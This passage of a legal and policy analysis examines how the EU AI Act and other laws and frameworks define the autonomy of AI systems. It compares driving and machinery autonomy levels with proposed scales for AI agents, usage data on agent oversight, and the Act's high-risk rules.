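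The Commission adds that human involvement can be indirect, for example through automated controls that let people delegate or supervise a system's operations. A company probably could not use this sentence to show that constant supervision makes its system non-autonomous, because supervising a machine is not "full manual" operation, and in the OECD's account autonomy starts with delegation.

Paragraph 18 is enough to decide most cases. Under it, a system that needs manually provided input but generates an output "by itself" has some independence of action. The Commission's example is an expert system that receives input from a person and produces a recommendation. By this standard, a benefits calculator acts with some independence when a welfare official types in a family's income and number of children and it works out the payment, and so does a pocket calculator when it multiplies two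 numbers.

The same paragraph could lead to a different result, because it requires the output to appear without a human having controlled it manually or "explicitly and exactly specified" it. The welfare officials did not specify that this particular family should get 412 euros, but they did specify the rule that produces that amount from the family's details. If specifying the rule counts as specifying the output, the benefits calculator does not meet the independence requirement, and the Parliament's earlier question about instructions arises again.

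The expert system example suggests that autonomy does not depend on who wrote the rules. Doctors may write every rule in such a system, and the Commission still says that the system produces its recommendation on its own. Paragraph 19 seems to support this reading, because the Commission explains there that autonomy refers to a system's ability to interact with its external environment "rather than a choice of a specific technique".

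The Act's list of outputs also supports a low threshold. Article 3(1) mentions recommendations next to decisions, and the Commission's example of a recommendation is a job candidate whom a recruitment system suggests and people then evaluate. If the employer applies the suggestion automatically, the Commission calls it a decision. A test that required the machine to act alone would exclude most recommendations. (The Commission also writes that predictions require the least human involvement of all the outputs, which is hard to square with its description of decisions as fully automated.)

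### A necessary condition that removes almost nothing

In paragraph 20, the European Commission calls the level of autonomy "a necessary condition" for being an AI system. Dropping this condition would add only systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs but that a person operates entirely by hand. It is hard to think of one, because a system that generates its own output already passes the test for autonomy in paragraph 18.

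The Commission writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", and that inference is key to bringing autonomy about. This comes close to saying that every system that infers has some autonomy. If so, the autonomy condition is necessary but excludes no system that infers. Of the two conditions, only inference then separates AI systems from other software, and it is hard to apply to regressions and expert systems.

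In paragraph 20 of its guidelines, the Commission refers to "some reasonable degree" of independence, while recital 12 requires only "some degree". The word "reasonable" could make the test stricter, and a court could rely on it to exclude very simple tools, but the guidelines do not define how little independence would be too little.

In a later passage, the Commission uses the word in a different sense from the one in paragraphs 14 to 20. It writes that some systems can infer in a narrow way but may fall outside the definition because of their limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". One of its examples is a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict network traffic and allocate power and bandwidth. Demand changes from moment to moment, so a person could hardly approve each allocation. The system is largely independent of human involvement,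 and its behaviour comes partly from data, but the Commission places it outside the Act. "Autonomously" here must therefore refer to how freely the software revises its own way of deciding.

### Whether the broad entrance is deliberate

The drafters may well have wanted a weak test. The OECD describes its definition as inclusive, covering systems from simple to complex, and says lawmakers may need "additional criteria" to narrow it for a specific context. It argues that a simple system can still carry risk, although showing that it is safe may take less work. The AI Act follows this plan by defining AI systems broadly and regulating a short list of uses.

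It also made sense not to tie the definition to particular technologies. According to the law firm CMS, in *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, the definition should ideally cover future techniques without amendment. A vague word like "autonomy" leaves room for such techniques.

A better argument for a weak test is that a strict one would undermine the Act's own duties. If the definition covered only systems that act without a person's approval, the bank could avoid the Act by having a loan officer click "confirm" under every score, without changing the model or reading the applications. The Act also requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under that definition, if the bank had an officer properly check every score, it would no longer have an AI system, and the oversight duty would no longer apply.

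The words "designed to operate" help for the same reason. They focus the definition on what the provider built, so a change in the bank's staffing does not affect whether the loan model meets it.

This is a good defence of a low threshold, but it doesn't explain why the definition needs one. The Act could have required only inference and covered practically the same systems. Perhaps the best explanation is diplomatic. Under Recital 12, the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations, and the OECD's text included a sentence about autonomy.

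The redundant word mostly causes confusion. A manager who reads that the Act covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" may conclude that a tool which only advises staff falls outside it. Lawyers also have to write a paragraph about autonomy in every assessment, though nearly every system will meet the requirement. The definition as a whole is uncertain enough that Villalobos-Quesada, in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, developed a framework just for applying Article 3(1).

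### The two kinds of independence crossed

A fourth test system makes the gap in this arrangement easier to see. A small investment firm runs a script that buys 100 shares of a company when the price falls 3% below its average of the past 20 days, and sells them when it rises 3% above. An employee wrote both rules and chose both thresholds, but the script trades all day with nobody watching.

Human involvement depends on how people use a system, so each of the three earlier systems has two places in the table.

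| | A person approves each result | Nobody approves each result |
|---|---|---|
| **People wrote all the rules** | Benefits calculator, when an official confirms every payment | Benefits calculator, when it pays overnight; trading script |
| **Rules partly come from data or from the system's own planning** | Loan model, when an officer decides; refund agent, when an employee approves every refund | Loan model, when the score triggers the refusal; refund agent, when it pays alone |

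The Parliament's 2020 definition covers the bottom row because it requires behaviour beyond the instructions and does not mention supervision. Lagodinsky's amendment, which ruled out interference by the owner, would have covered only the bottom right cell. The AI Act's autonomy condition on its own covers all four cells, since the system calculates the payment even when an official confirms it.

With inference added, the AI Act covers the bottom row too. The two laws define autonomy differently, yet they would have separated these four systems in the same way. They differ more on borderline systems. The Act can cover expert systems even if experts wrote all their rules, which puts them in the top row, and it leaves out some simple learned systems in the bottom row that the Parliament would have included.

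Neither text covers the top right cell, where a machine with fixed rules acts alone. Such machines can do a lot of damage quickly. In August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital installed new order-routing code on seven of eight servers, and an old function on the eighth started sending unintended orders. The firm lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. The software followed fixed rules rather than learned ones, and it sent orders quickly without a person having to approve them.

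The EU regulates this kind of machine through its securities law. The 2014 directive on financial markets, usually called MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". That covers the script and would also cover a neural network doing the same job. Firms that trade this way need effective risk controls, including trading limits. Independence from human involvement therefore decides whether these duties apply. The test works well here, probably because the definition concerns one activity and one obvious danger, whereas a general law with the same test would cover lifts, boilers and airbags.

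### Other laws and their wordings

Most newer laws outside the EU also use some version of the OECD's definition, so they rely on inference as well.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, copies the OECD's definition almost word for word. It puts varying levels of autonomy in a separate sentence, so autonomy is even less of a condition than in the AI Act. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from members of the Council of Europe.

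South Korea's framework act on AI took effect in January 2026. It defines an AI system as one that infers outputs such as predictions and decisions for given objectives, with various levels of autonomy and adaptability. It separately defines artificial intelligence as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning and reasoning. A Korean court could also use the second definition to exclude the trading script without discussing autonomy.

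Since January 2025, California has used one definition across several statutes, which requires a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". A literal reading would exclude an agent that always works alone, because its level of autonomy never varies. Nobody seems to read it that way, which suggests that people think the phrase adds nothing to the definition.

Colorado's AI act, as signed in May 2024, defines an AI system by inference, objectives and outputs, but not by autonomy. Legislators postponed the act in 2025, before its duties applied. Comparing its definition with the EU AI Act's is the closest thing to a test of whether the EU's autonomy condition matters. Colorado's definition would cover both versions of the loan model and the refund agent, as the EU's does, and the same argument for excluding the trading script applies under both laws.

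The British government took a different approach in its March 2023 white paper, which was a policy document for regulators, not a statute. It described AI by two characteristics, "adaptivity" and "autonomy". Adaptivity meant that a system is trained, once or continually, and works from patterns that people often cannot easily discern. This is close to independence from instructions, and much broader than the AI Act's "adaptiveness", which refers to learning during use. Autonomy meant that some systems can make decisions without the express intent or ongoing control of a human. The white paper therefore covers both kinds of independence. It says that adaptivity makes a result hard to explain and that autonomy makes it hard to assign responsibility.

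The US defence authorisation act for 2019 has the oldest of these definitions and the only one in which supervision makes a real difference to whether a system counts as AI. Its first category includes any artificial system that performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. Share prices are varying and unpredictable, so the trading script arguably counts as AI. The script would no longer fall into this category if an employee had to approve each trade. The loan model counts with or without oversight because it meets the learning condition.

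The White House budget office apparently found this too broad. Its 2024 guidance for federal agencies used the act's definition but excluded systems whose behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules". The EU's recital 12 makes nearly the same exclusion. Both governments had a text that mentioned human involvement but needed a sentence about instructions to exclude ordinary software.

| Wording | Fixed rules, person approves | Fixed rules, unattended | Learned, person approves | Learned, unattended |
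|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, 2020 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, autonomy condition alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, whole definition | Mostly no | Mostly no | Mostly yes | Mostly yes |
| Council of Europe, South Korea, California, Colorado | Mostly no | Mostly no | Yes | Yes |
| UK white paper, 2023 | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| US defence act, without the 2024 guidance | No | Yes, if conditions are unpredictable | Yes | Yes |
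| MiFID II (trading only) | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Britain's entry is "unclear" because it is uncertain whether a model that produces a score "makes a decision" when a loan officer has the last word. The entries in the fourth row assume that courts elsewhere will read "infers" roughly as the EU does, which they may not. The OECD and the European Commission have almost identical definitions of AI, but they treat chess programs differently. The OECD attributes the good moves of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to its "prodigious ability to reason" about future positions, while the Commission uses a chess program with minimax search as an example of software that is not AI.

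### The definition in court

When the European Commission first issued its guidelines on the definition of an AI system, it promised to update them as necessary in light of practical experience and new questions (*The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, 2025). It has not replaced the July 2025 version, and its *AI Act* page still linked to the 2025 guidelines in October 2026. Its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, from May 2026, quote Article 3(1) in its original wording.

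Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The first request to mention the AI Act arrived in November 2024 from the district court in Sofia, where a mobile phone company was suing a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees was subject to Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems.

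The Bulgarian court sent 17 questions, reproduced in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), but did not ask what an AI system is. Article 86 of the Act applies only if the system is an AI system and is high-risk. Yet one question refers to invoices generated by "artificial intelligence or another automated system without human intervention", as though the absence of human involvement were enough for the Act to apply.

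Several questions concern compensation for ending a contract early, which includes the difference between the standard and promotional fees for the remaining months. With a standard fee of 15 euros, a promotional fee of 10 euros and eight months remaining, that part would be 8 × 5 = 40 euros. A program that calculates this for thousands of customers easily passes the autonomy test because it needs no person at each step. But it applies a formula written by a person, and unless the company's software does something more elaborate, it infers nothing. The European Commission makes the same distinction in its 2026 draft, warning that not every automated decision-making system falls within the Act.

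In May 2026, *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) still listed the case as pending. Smith thought it could not yet succeed under Article 86. The Sofia court had meanwhile sent another request in the dispute between the same parties. The Court of Justice rejected that request as manifestly inadmissible on 18 December 2025 because it lacked sufficient information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

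Another Bulgarian case comes closer to the definition. In a dispute between two insurers, a court-appointed expert used software to prepare a report for the judge. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026), the program automatically simulates a road accident from data that the expert enters. This is almost exactly the situation in paragraph 18 of the guidelines, where the input is manual and the system generates the output by itself. The expert also checked the results, but this does not affect whether the program has some independence of action.

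It is much less certain whether the simulator infers. If it applies equations of motion that programmers wrote, it is ordinary software. Even if it uses machine learning to speed up or approximate the physics, the European Commission's guidelines would probably exclude it, since they exclude weather models that do this.

The Sofia court's first question, as reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, is whether a high-risk AI system includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" and helps the expert. The word "or" would make automation sufficient even without any AI, so a plain yes would bring everything in the benefits calculator's row much closer to being covered by the Act. The Court may well avoid deciding whether the simulator is an AI system. EU Law Radar, which lists the case as pending, points out that the relevant high-risk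 category covers systems meant to assist a judicial authority, and that a court-appointed expert is not one on a literal reading. The judges could answer no on that ground alone.

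## Degrees of autonomy: vehicles, machinery and AI agents

The accident simulator in the Bulgarian case and a pocket calculator both have some independence from human involvement. Neither the AI Act nor the other general AI laws provide a scale for comparing their autonomy, although the Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" suggests that such a comparison is possible.

Engineers have used scales of autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' AI agents by risk, traces them back to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea machines. A court can use a scale only if it specifies a task, a person's role in that task, and a test of whether anyone still performs that role. Rules for a single industry can specify all three because the machine's purpose is clear.

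### Six levels of driving

The best-known scale, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is for cars. SAE, an association of engineers, defines the levels by how much of the driving the vehicle does and what remains for the person:

| Level | What the vehicle does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automated driving | Drives |
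| 1 | One function, such as steering support | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Several functions together, such as steering and acceleration | Stays engaged all the time |
| 3 | All the driving, under certain conditions | Stays ready to take over |
| 4 | All the driving, under certain conditions | Nothing, while those conditions last |
| 5 | All the driving, under all conditions | Nothing |

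The level depends on how much of the driving is left to a person, not on how skilled the system is. A shuttle that drives slowly around a fenced car park with nobody on board can be Level 4, while a car that steers and brakes in heavy motorway traffic is Level 2 if its driver has to keep watching.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) points out that the SAE levels combine where the vehicle can drive, who does the driving and who takes over when something goes wrong. At Level 3 the vehicle takes on the whole driving task, and at Level 4 it no longer needs a person as backup. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in the conditions in which the vehicle can drive. One number can cover all of this because the steps have a natural order. It would make little sense to remove the human backup before the vehicle could do all the driving. The line between Levels 3 and 4 was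 apparently still unclear to many readers, since SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between them among that year's main changes.

Naming the task also explains why an airbag hardly seems autonomous even though it acts without human control. It does none of the driving, so it has no effect on the vehicle's level. SAE leaves out systems that only warn the driver, because they neither do any of the driving nor change the driver's role. Crash-avoidance features that intervene, such as automatic emergency braking, can appear in a vehicle at any level.

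But a level describes only what the person is supposed to do, which the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash apparently wasn't doing.

### The British test: nobody driving and nobody watching

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a single threshold for autonomy. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". Control means controlling the vehicle's motion, so a passenger who only chooses the destination is not in control. This is much clearer than the AI Act's "human involvement", which could also cover choosing a destination.

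The law firm Slaughter and May, in *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, concludes that "hands off, eyes on" steering should fail the Act's self-driving test because the driver still watches the road. That puts the British threshold for self-driving roughly between SAE Levels 2 and 3.

If the driver of a car with such steering falls asleep on the motorway, nobody is watching, so on a literal reading the car has begun to travel "autonomously". The Act avoids this absurd result with a second test for whether a vehicle is self-driving. Someone must have designed or adapted the vehicle with the intention that it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. Whether it passes depends on where and in what circumstances it is meant to travel, so the same car might pass on motorways and fail in towns.

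Criminal liability depends on these definitions. In an authorised vehicle with the right feature switched on, a person who could take control but isn't doing so is the "user-in-charge". Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, that person generally commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. A driver with "eyes on" steering does not have this protection. The definition was not in force when Parliament passed the Act, and SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a note from another law firm, described the provisions as still not in force.

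### Machinery that has a supervisor

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines with moving parts, such as robots that carry pallets around a warehouse. It excludes aircraft, weapons, and motor vehicles that fall under the EU's vehicle approval rules. The older directive assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement, which left a gap once robots started moving by themselves.

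Mobile machinery is autonomous under the new rules if it has a mode in which its essential safety functions work throughout its travel and working area without an operator constantly interacting with it. The manufacturer's instructions must describe the intended travel, the working areas and the danger zones.

The regulation also provides for a supervisor who monitors the robot while it is in autonomous mode, according to *The new machinery regulation is published* by CEMA, which represents European makers of farm machinery. The robot must send information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop and restart it.

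An employee who watches a screen, ready to press a stop button, therefore affects a machine's legal status differently under the two laws. In Britain, a car supervised this way is not travelling autonomously, even if the employee is in a distant office, because the Act doesn't require the "individual" to be on board. The warehouse robot is still autonomous, and its supervisor is part of its safety design. The difference makes some sense, since a pallet robot can usually stop safely when something goes wrong, and a car in the fast lane can't. But "autonomous" therefore has no fixed relation to supervision, even in laws that define it by what people do.

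Definitions of autonomous weapons have a similar form. The US Defense Department's definition, for example, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention.

### When there is no single task

Driving has had one human role, the driver, for more than a century. The language model inside the refund agent could also write the shop's advertisements or negotiate with its suppliers, and nobody has defined a person's role across all these jobs. The manager might approve every refund but never look at the advertisements, so a single level of autonomy for "the agent" would be wrong for at least one of the jobs.

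In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the levels of driving automation to AI agents by replacing the driving task with "tasks" in general. Their scale runs from A.0, where the system can act only as a person dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight or control. At A.3, it performs most tasks independently but still relies on a person for critical decisions.

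Whether an agent performs "the majority of tasks" depends on how one counts them. Suppose handling a refund involves five tasks: reading the complaint, looking up the order, requesting a photograph, choosing the remedy and paying. If the agent does the first three and an employee does the rest, the agent performs three tasks out of five, which is a majority. But if the shop's handbook counts the first three as a single task, "preparing the file", the same work is only one task out of three.

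Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't rely on autonomy alone. They also grade an agent's efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings, and how consequential those surroundings are), the complexity of its goals, and its generality. Every grade runs from 0 to 5, and together they make up a profile. Their examples include some older systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
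|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy, but AlphaGo can affect only a game, while Claude can operate a computer. Rating efficacy separately from autonomy is a good answer to Wagner's complaint that a self-taught chess program is autonomous and harmless. The profile can also change without any change to the model. If the shop gives the refund agent access to the payment account, the agent's efficacy rises immediately.

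But a profile is harder to use as a legal threshold than a single level. Waymo's car clearly outranks AlphaGo, which has lower grades in every column. Waymo's car and Claude are harder to rank, since the car has more autonomy and efficacy and Claude has more generality. A legislator would have to decide how much each column counts, which the paper leaves open.

Level numbers can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, lists scales that grade autonomy by the agent's performance, the agent's role, or the user's role. On one scale, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 because a person calls on it for help, while on another, the user is a "consultant" at level 3 because the agent leads the work and calls on the user. Cihon and colleagues list another scale, where level 3 means tasks of up to a few hours. A contract that promised "no more than level 3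 autonomy" would be nearly meaningless unless it named the scale.

### Grading the refund agent by the manager's role

The scale with the user as "consultant" comes from Feng and colleagues, who define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It is closer to the vehicle rules than most proposals are, because each level describes something a person does:

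| Level | User's role | The user's part in the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the logs and switch the agent off |

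Suppose the shop manager asks the refund agent to clear the backlog by Friday, and the agent may pay up to 200 euros without asking.

The agent is at level 4 because it must wait for the manager to approve any payment above 200 euros, such as the 240 euros owed to a customer for a coffee machine. At level 1, the user does the planning, but here the manager sets the deadline and the agent decides which complaint to open first and what to do about it. Level 2 is ruled out because the manager sees a list of settled complaints and can't step in to rewrite a reply that the agent is drafting. The agent isn't at level 3 either, since it doesn't ask whether the shop would rather give the owner of the broken lamp a refund or a voucher. If the shop removed the 200-euro limit and left the manager only a log and an off switch, the agent would be at level 5.

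This took four questions, all of which a shop manager could answer. Grading the agent becomes harder if an employee does the approving. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which the employee didn't do. The customer also makes a request, and sends a photograph when the agent asks for one. Anyone grading the agent therefore has to decide first whose involvement counts.

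Feng and colleagues also propose a test for an agent's level of autonomy. The agent works through a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a required success rate, a person helps a little more in each round until it reaches that rate, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. Suppose the test consists of 200 old complaints. The agent settles 180 of them correctly alone (90%), and 192 when a manager can approve or reject its payments (96%). It is at level 4 if the required rate is 95%, and at level 5 if the required rate is 90%.

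That fits poorly with their separation of autonomy from capability. A careless agent that never consults anyone might fail the test when working alone and get a low level, even though it would run unattended in the shop. The questions about the manager's role seem the better guide to what the designers built.

The levels could be used in an "autonomy certificate", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent can operate with given tools in a given setting. The developer would have to renew it after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new setting. Feng and colleagues concede that the level may matter less than it appears to, because an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous poses similar risks to one that needs none.

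### Reading autonomy from the code

Testing an agent by running it can be expensive, and dangerous if the agent can do real damage. Cihon and colleagues therefore graded agents by reading their code. They chose AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and ten applications that use it. For each application, three researchers gave a low, middle or high grade on five attributes:

- which actions the system can take
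- what environment it runs in
- whether the interactions between its agents are fixed in advance
- when it consults a person
- how well people can see what it is doing

Some of the evidence is a single line of code, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, while one set to "never" doesn't wait for anyone once it has started. Seven of the ten applications received the high autonomy grade for consulting people, meaning their agents never consult the user. Eight received it for actions, mostly because they can run code and so do almost anything software can do. The refund agent would get the same grade for actions if it could write and run its own payment programs.

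The three researchers agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed less about actions, scoring only 0.30, partly because developers add their own tools and someone reading the code may miss what those tools can do. A reader may also misjudge how much people oversee the system, since one agent may chat with the user while a dozen others work behind it unsupervised. It is unclear how to compare an agent that needs approval after every mouse click with one that needs it only after trying several ways of finding information.

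The method counts an agent's powers as part of its autonomy, but Feng and colleagues don't. In their terms, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and little "agency". Their use of "autonomy" is closer to the AI Act's. A safety inspector would want to know both what an agent can do and how independently it runs, and should probably assess the two separately, as the profiles do.

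Most developers in the sample had kept AutoGen's default settings. The people who write those defaults may therefore influence agents' autonomy more than any definition does, at least until users start changing the settings.

### What people let agents do

Users do change them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used the company's models between late 2025 and early 2026. It uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Claude classified the material because privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading it.

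The researchers measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It rose smoothly across Anthropic's model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may have come to trust the agent and given it bigger jobs. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

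By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking each step and start watching for problems. That is plausible, though experienced users may also have harder projects, on which more goes wrong.

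Among the actions of other companies' agents, 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, perhaps because it is impractical to approve several hundred steps one at a time.

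Claude also scored groups of similar actions for autonomy and risk from 1 to 10. Sending automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 and 4.8. Although the scores are rough and some of the actions may have been simulations, the results support Wagner's objection that a machine's autonomy is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

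These figures are already old for this field, and they come from one company's customers. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result before they release it. A newer study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. By then, users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

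### Why a level fixed at design may not last

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. In its figures, hardly any stretch of work in Claude Code lasted even one hour. It compares this with an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, as the company partly admits. METR's five-hour figure is the time a person would need, and a model may finish the same work much faster. METR's tests also have no real consequences, whereas a user whose company depends on the code has good reason to interrupt. Data from Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff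 let the agent do more and got better results, although the model and the product were presumably improving at the same time.

The approval setting is a serious problem for a scale based on the user's role, because it can change that role without any change to the model. With the default setting, the user of Claude Code approves every action. With automatic approval, the same user is close to being an observer. A certificate for the default setting would be wrong in more than 40% of the most experienced users' sessions, while a certificate for the most permissive setting would overstate the agent's autonomy in most of the other sessions.

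An agent's own behaviour also affects its level of autonomy. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so it could behave like a level 3 agent on one task and a level 5 agent on another. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product create autonomy together, and that tests before release can't fully capture it.

The AI Act's definition avoids this difficulty by referring to how a system is "designed to operate". That wording works for a threshold but would work badly for a scale, since the staff's habits are much of what the scale is supposed to measure. A provider could fix the level of autonomy more firmly by preventing users from turning approvals off. Anthropic opposes laws that would require this, arguing that approving every action creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has an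 interest in this conclusion because it sells the agents, but the argument has some force, since a manager who approves 300 refunds an hour is probably not reading them.

### Official guidance on agents

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system don't divide autonomy into levels. Levels are unnecessary because the AI Act's threshold for autonomy is so low.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four degrees of human involvement and cites Feng and colleagues' levels as their source. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

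| Degree | When the agent needs a person |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | At significant steps, such as any payment |
| Agent operates, human approves | At critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never while it works, though someone may audit it later |

Singapore's scale derives directly from Feng and colleagues' scale. With its 200-euro limit, the refund agent has the third degree of autonomy on Singapore's scale, which matches its level 4 on the original. If the manager had to approve every refund, the agent would drop to Singapore's second degree but arguably stay at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the manager would still only be approving refunds.

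The Singapore framework defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how much people are involved. An agent that has to follow a written procedure has less autonomy than one that uses its own judgement, even if nobody watches either. The framework therefore covers both instructions, the European Parliament's focus in 2020, and human involvement, the AI Act's focus, and it treats instructions as a matter of degree.

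IMDA separates autonomy from an agent's "action-space", meaning what its tools and permissions allow it to do. It lists autonomy among the factors that make an error more likely, and access to sensitive data and the reversibility of actions among those that affect how serious an error would be. IMDA uses the concept more carefully than the Parliament did in its definition of high risk.

The framework doesn't prescribe a degree of autonomy for any particular use, but it includes examples of how companies choose one. Dayos, a software company, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts after the requesting employee confirms its proposal, and a reviewer audits a sample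 every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent diagnoses the fault, but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Dayos assigned an autonomy level to each type of request, so its single agent has several levels. This ties each level to a named task, which is what makes the driving levels work, but someone has to list the tasks and update the list as the agent learns to do more.

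## From definition to duty: which systems must be overseen under the AI Act

The software company Dayos decided how closely to supervise its agent by sorting the requests it handles. The AI Act also relies on lists, but EU legislators wrote them, and they cover products and uses rather than degrees of autonomy. The Act requires that people be able to oversee software only if it is an AI system, is high-risk because of its product type or its use, and does not qualify for an exemption for minor tasks.

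### Products and listed uses

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 set out two situations in which Article 6 makes an AI system high-risk. In the first, the system is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex I includes laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. A program that looks for tumours in scans will usually be high-risk under this test because it is itself a medical device.

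The second situation concerns uses. Annex III lists them in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that the point on essential services contains four uses. One is deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them. Another is evaluating people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. (The other two are pricing life and health insurance and handling emergency calls.)

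Neither situation depends on how autonomous the system is. A listed use depends on the system's intended purpose, which the European Commission looks for in everything the provider publishes about the system, including advertisements and sales materials. A provider therefore can't claim a more limited purpose in the manual than in its advertising.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some systems even though Annex III lists their use. The law firm William Fry, in William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, calls it a "filter mechanism". The system must pose no significant risk of harm, and it must do one of four things. In a bank's lending department, they might look like this:

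- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by branch
- improving the result of work a person has finished, such as tidying the wording of an officer's letter
- detecting departures from earlier decisions, such as flagging an officer who has become unusually strict
- a preparatory task, such as translating a foreign payslip before an officer reads it

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation. The loan-scoring model does this, so it is high-risk even if a loan officer makes every decision.

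The assistant AFME described is harder to classify. It gathers documents and drafts a credit memo but does not score the applicant. Checking whether a payslip is missing looks preparatory, but describing the applicant's income as unstable in the memo is already an evaluation, and the officer may well adopt it.

The exemption brings back something like human involvement, because a system can qualify only if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. But *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines still treat a system as high-risk if the person reviewing its output cannot in practice overturn it. For example, a system would remain high-risk if the loan officer reviewing its output could only click "confirm".

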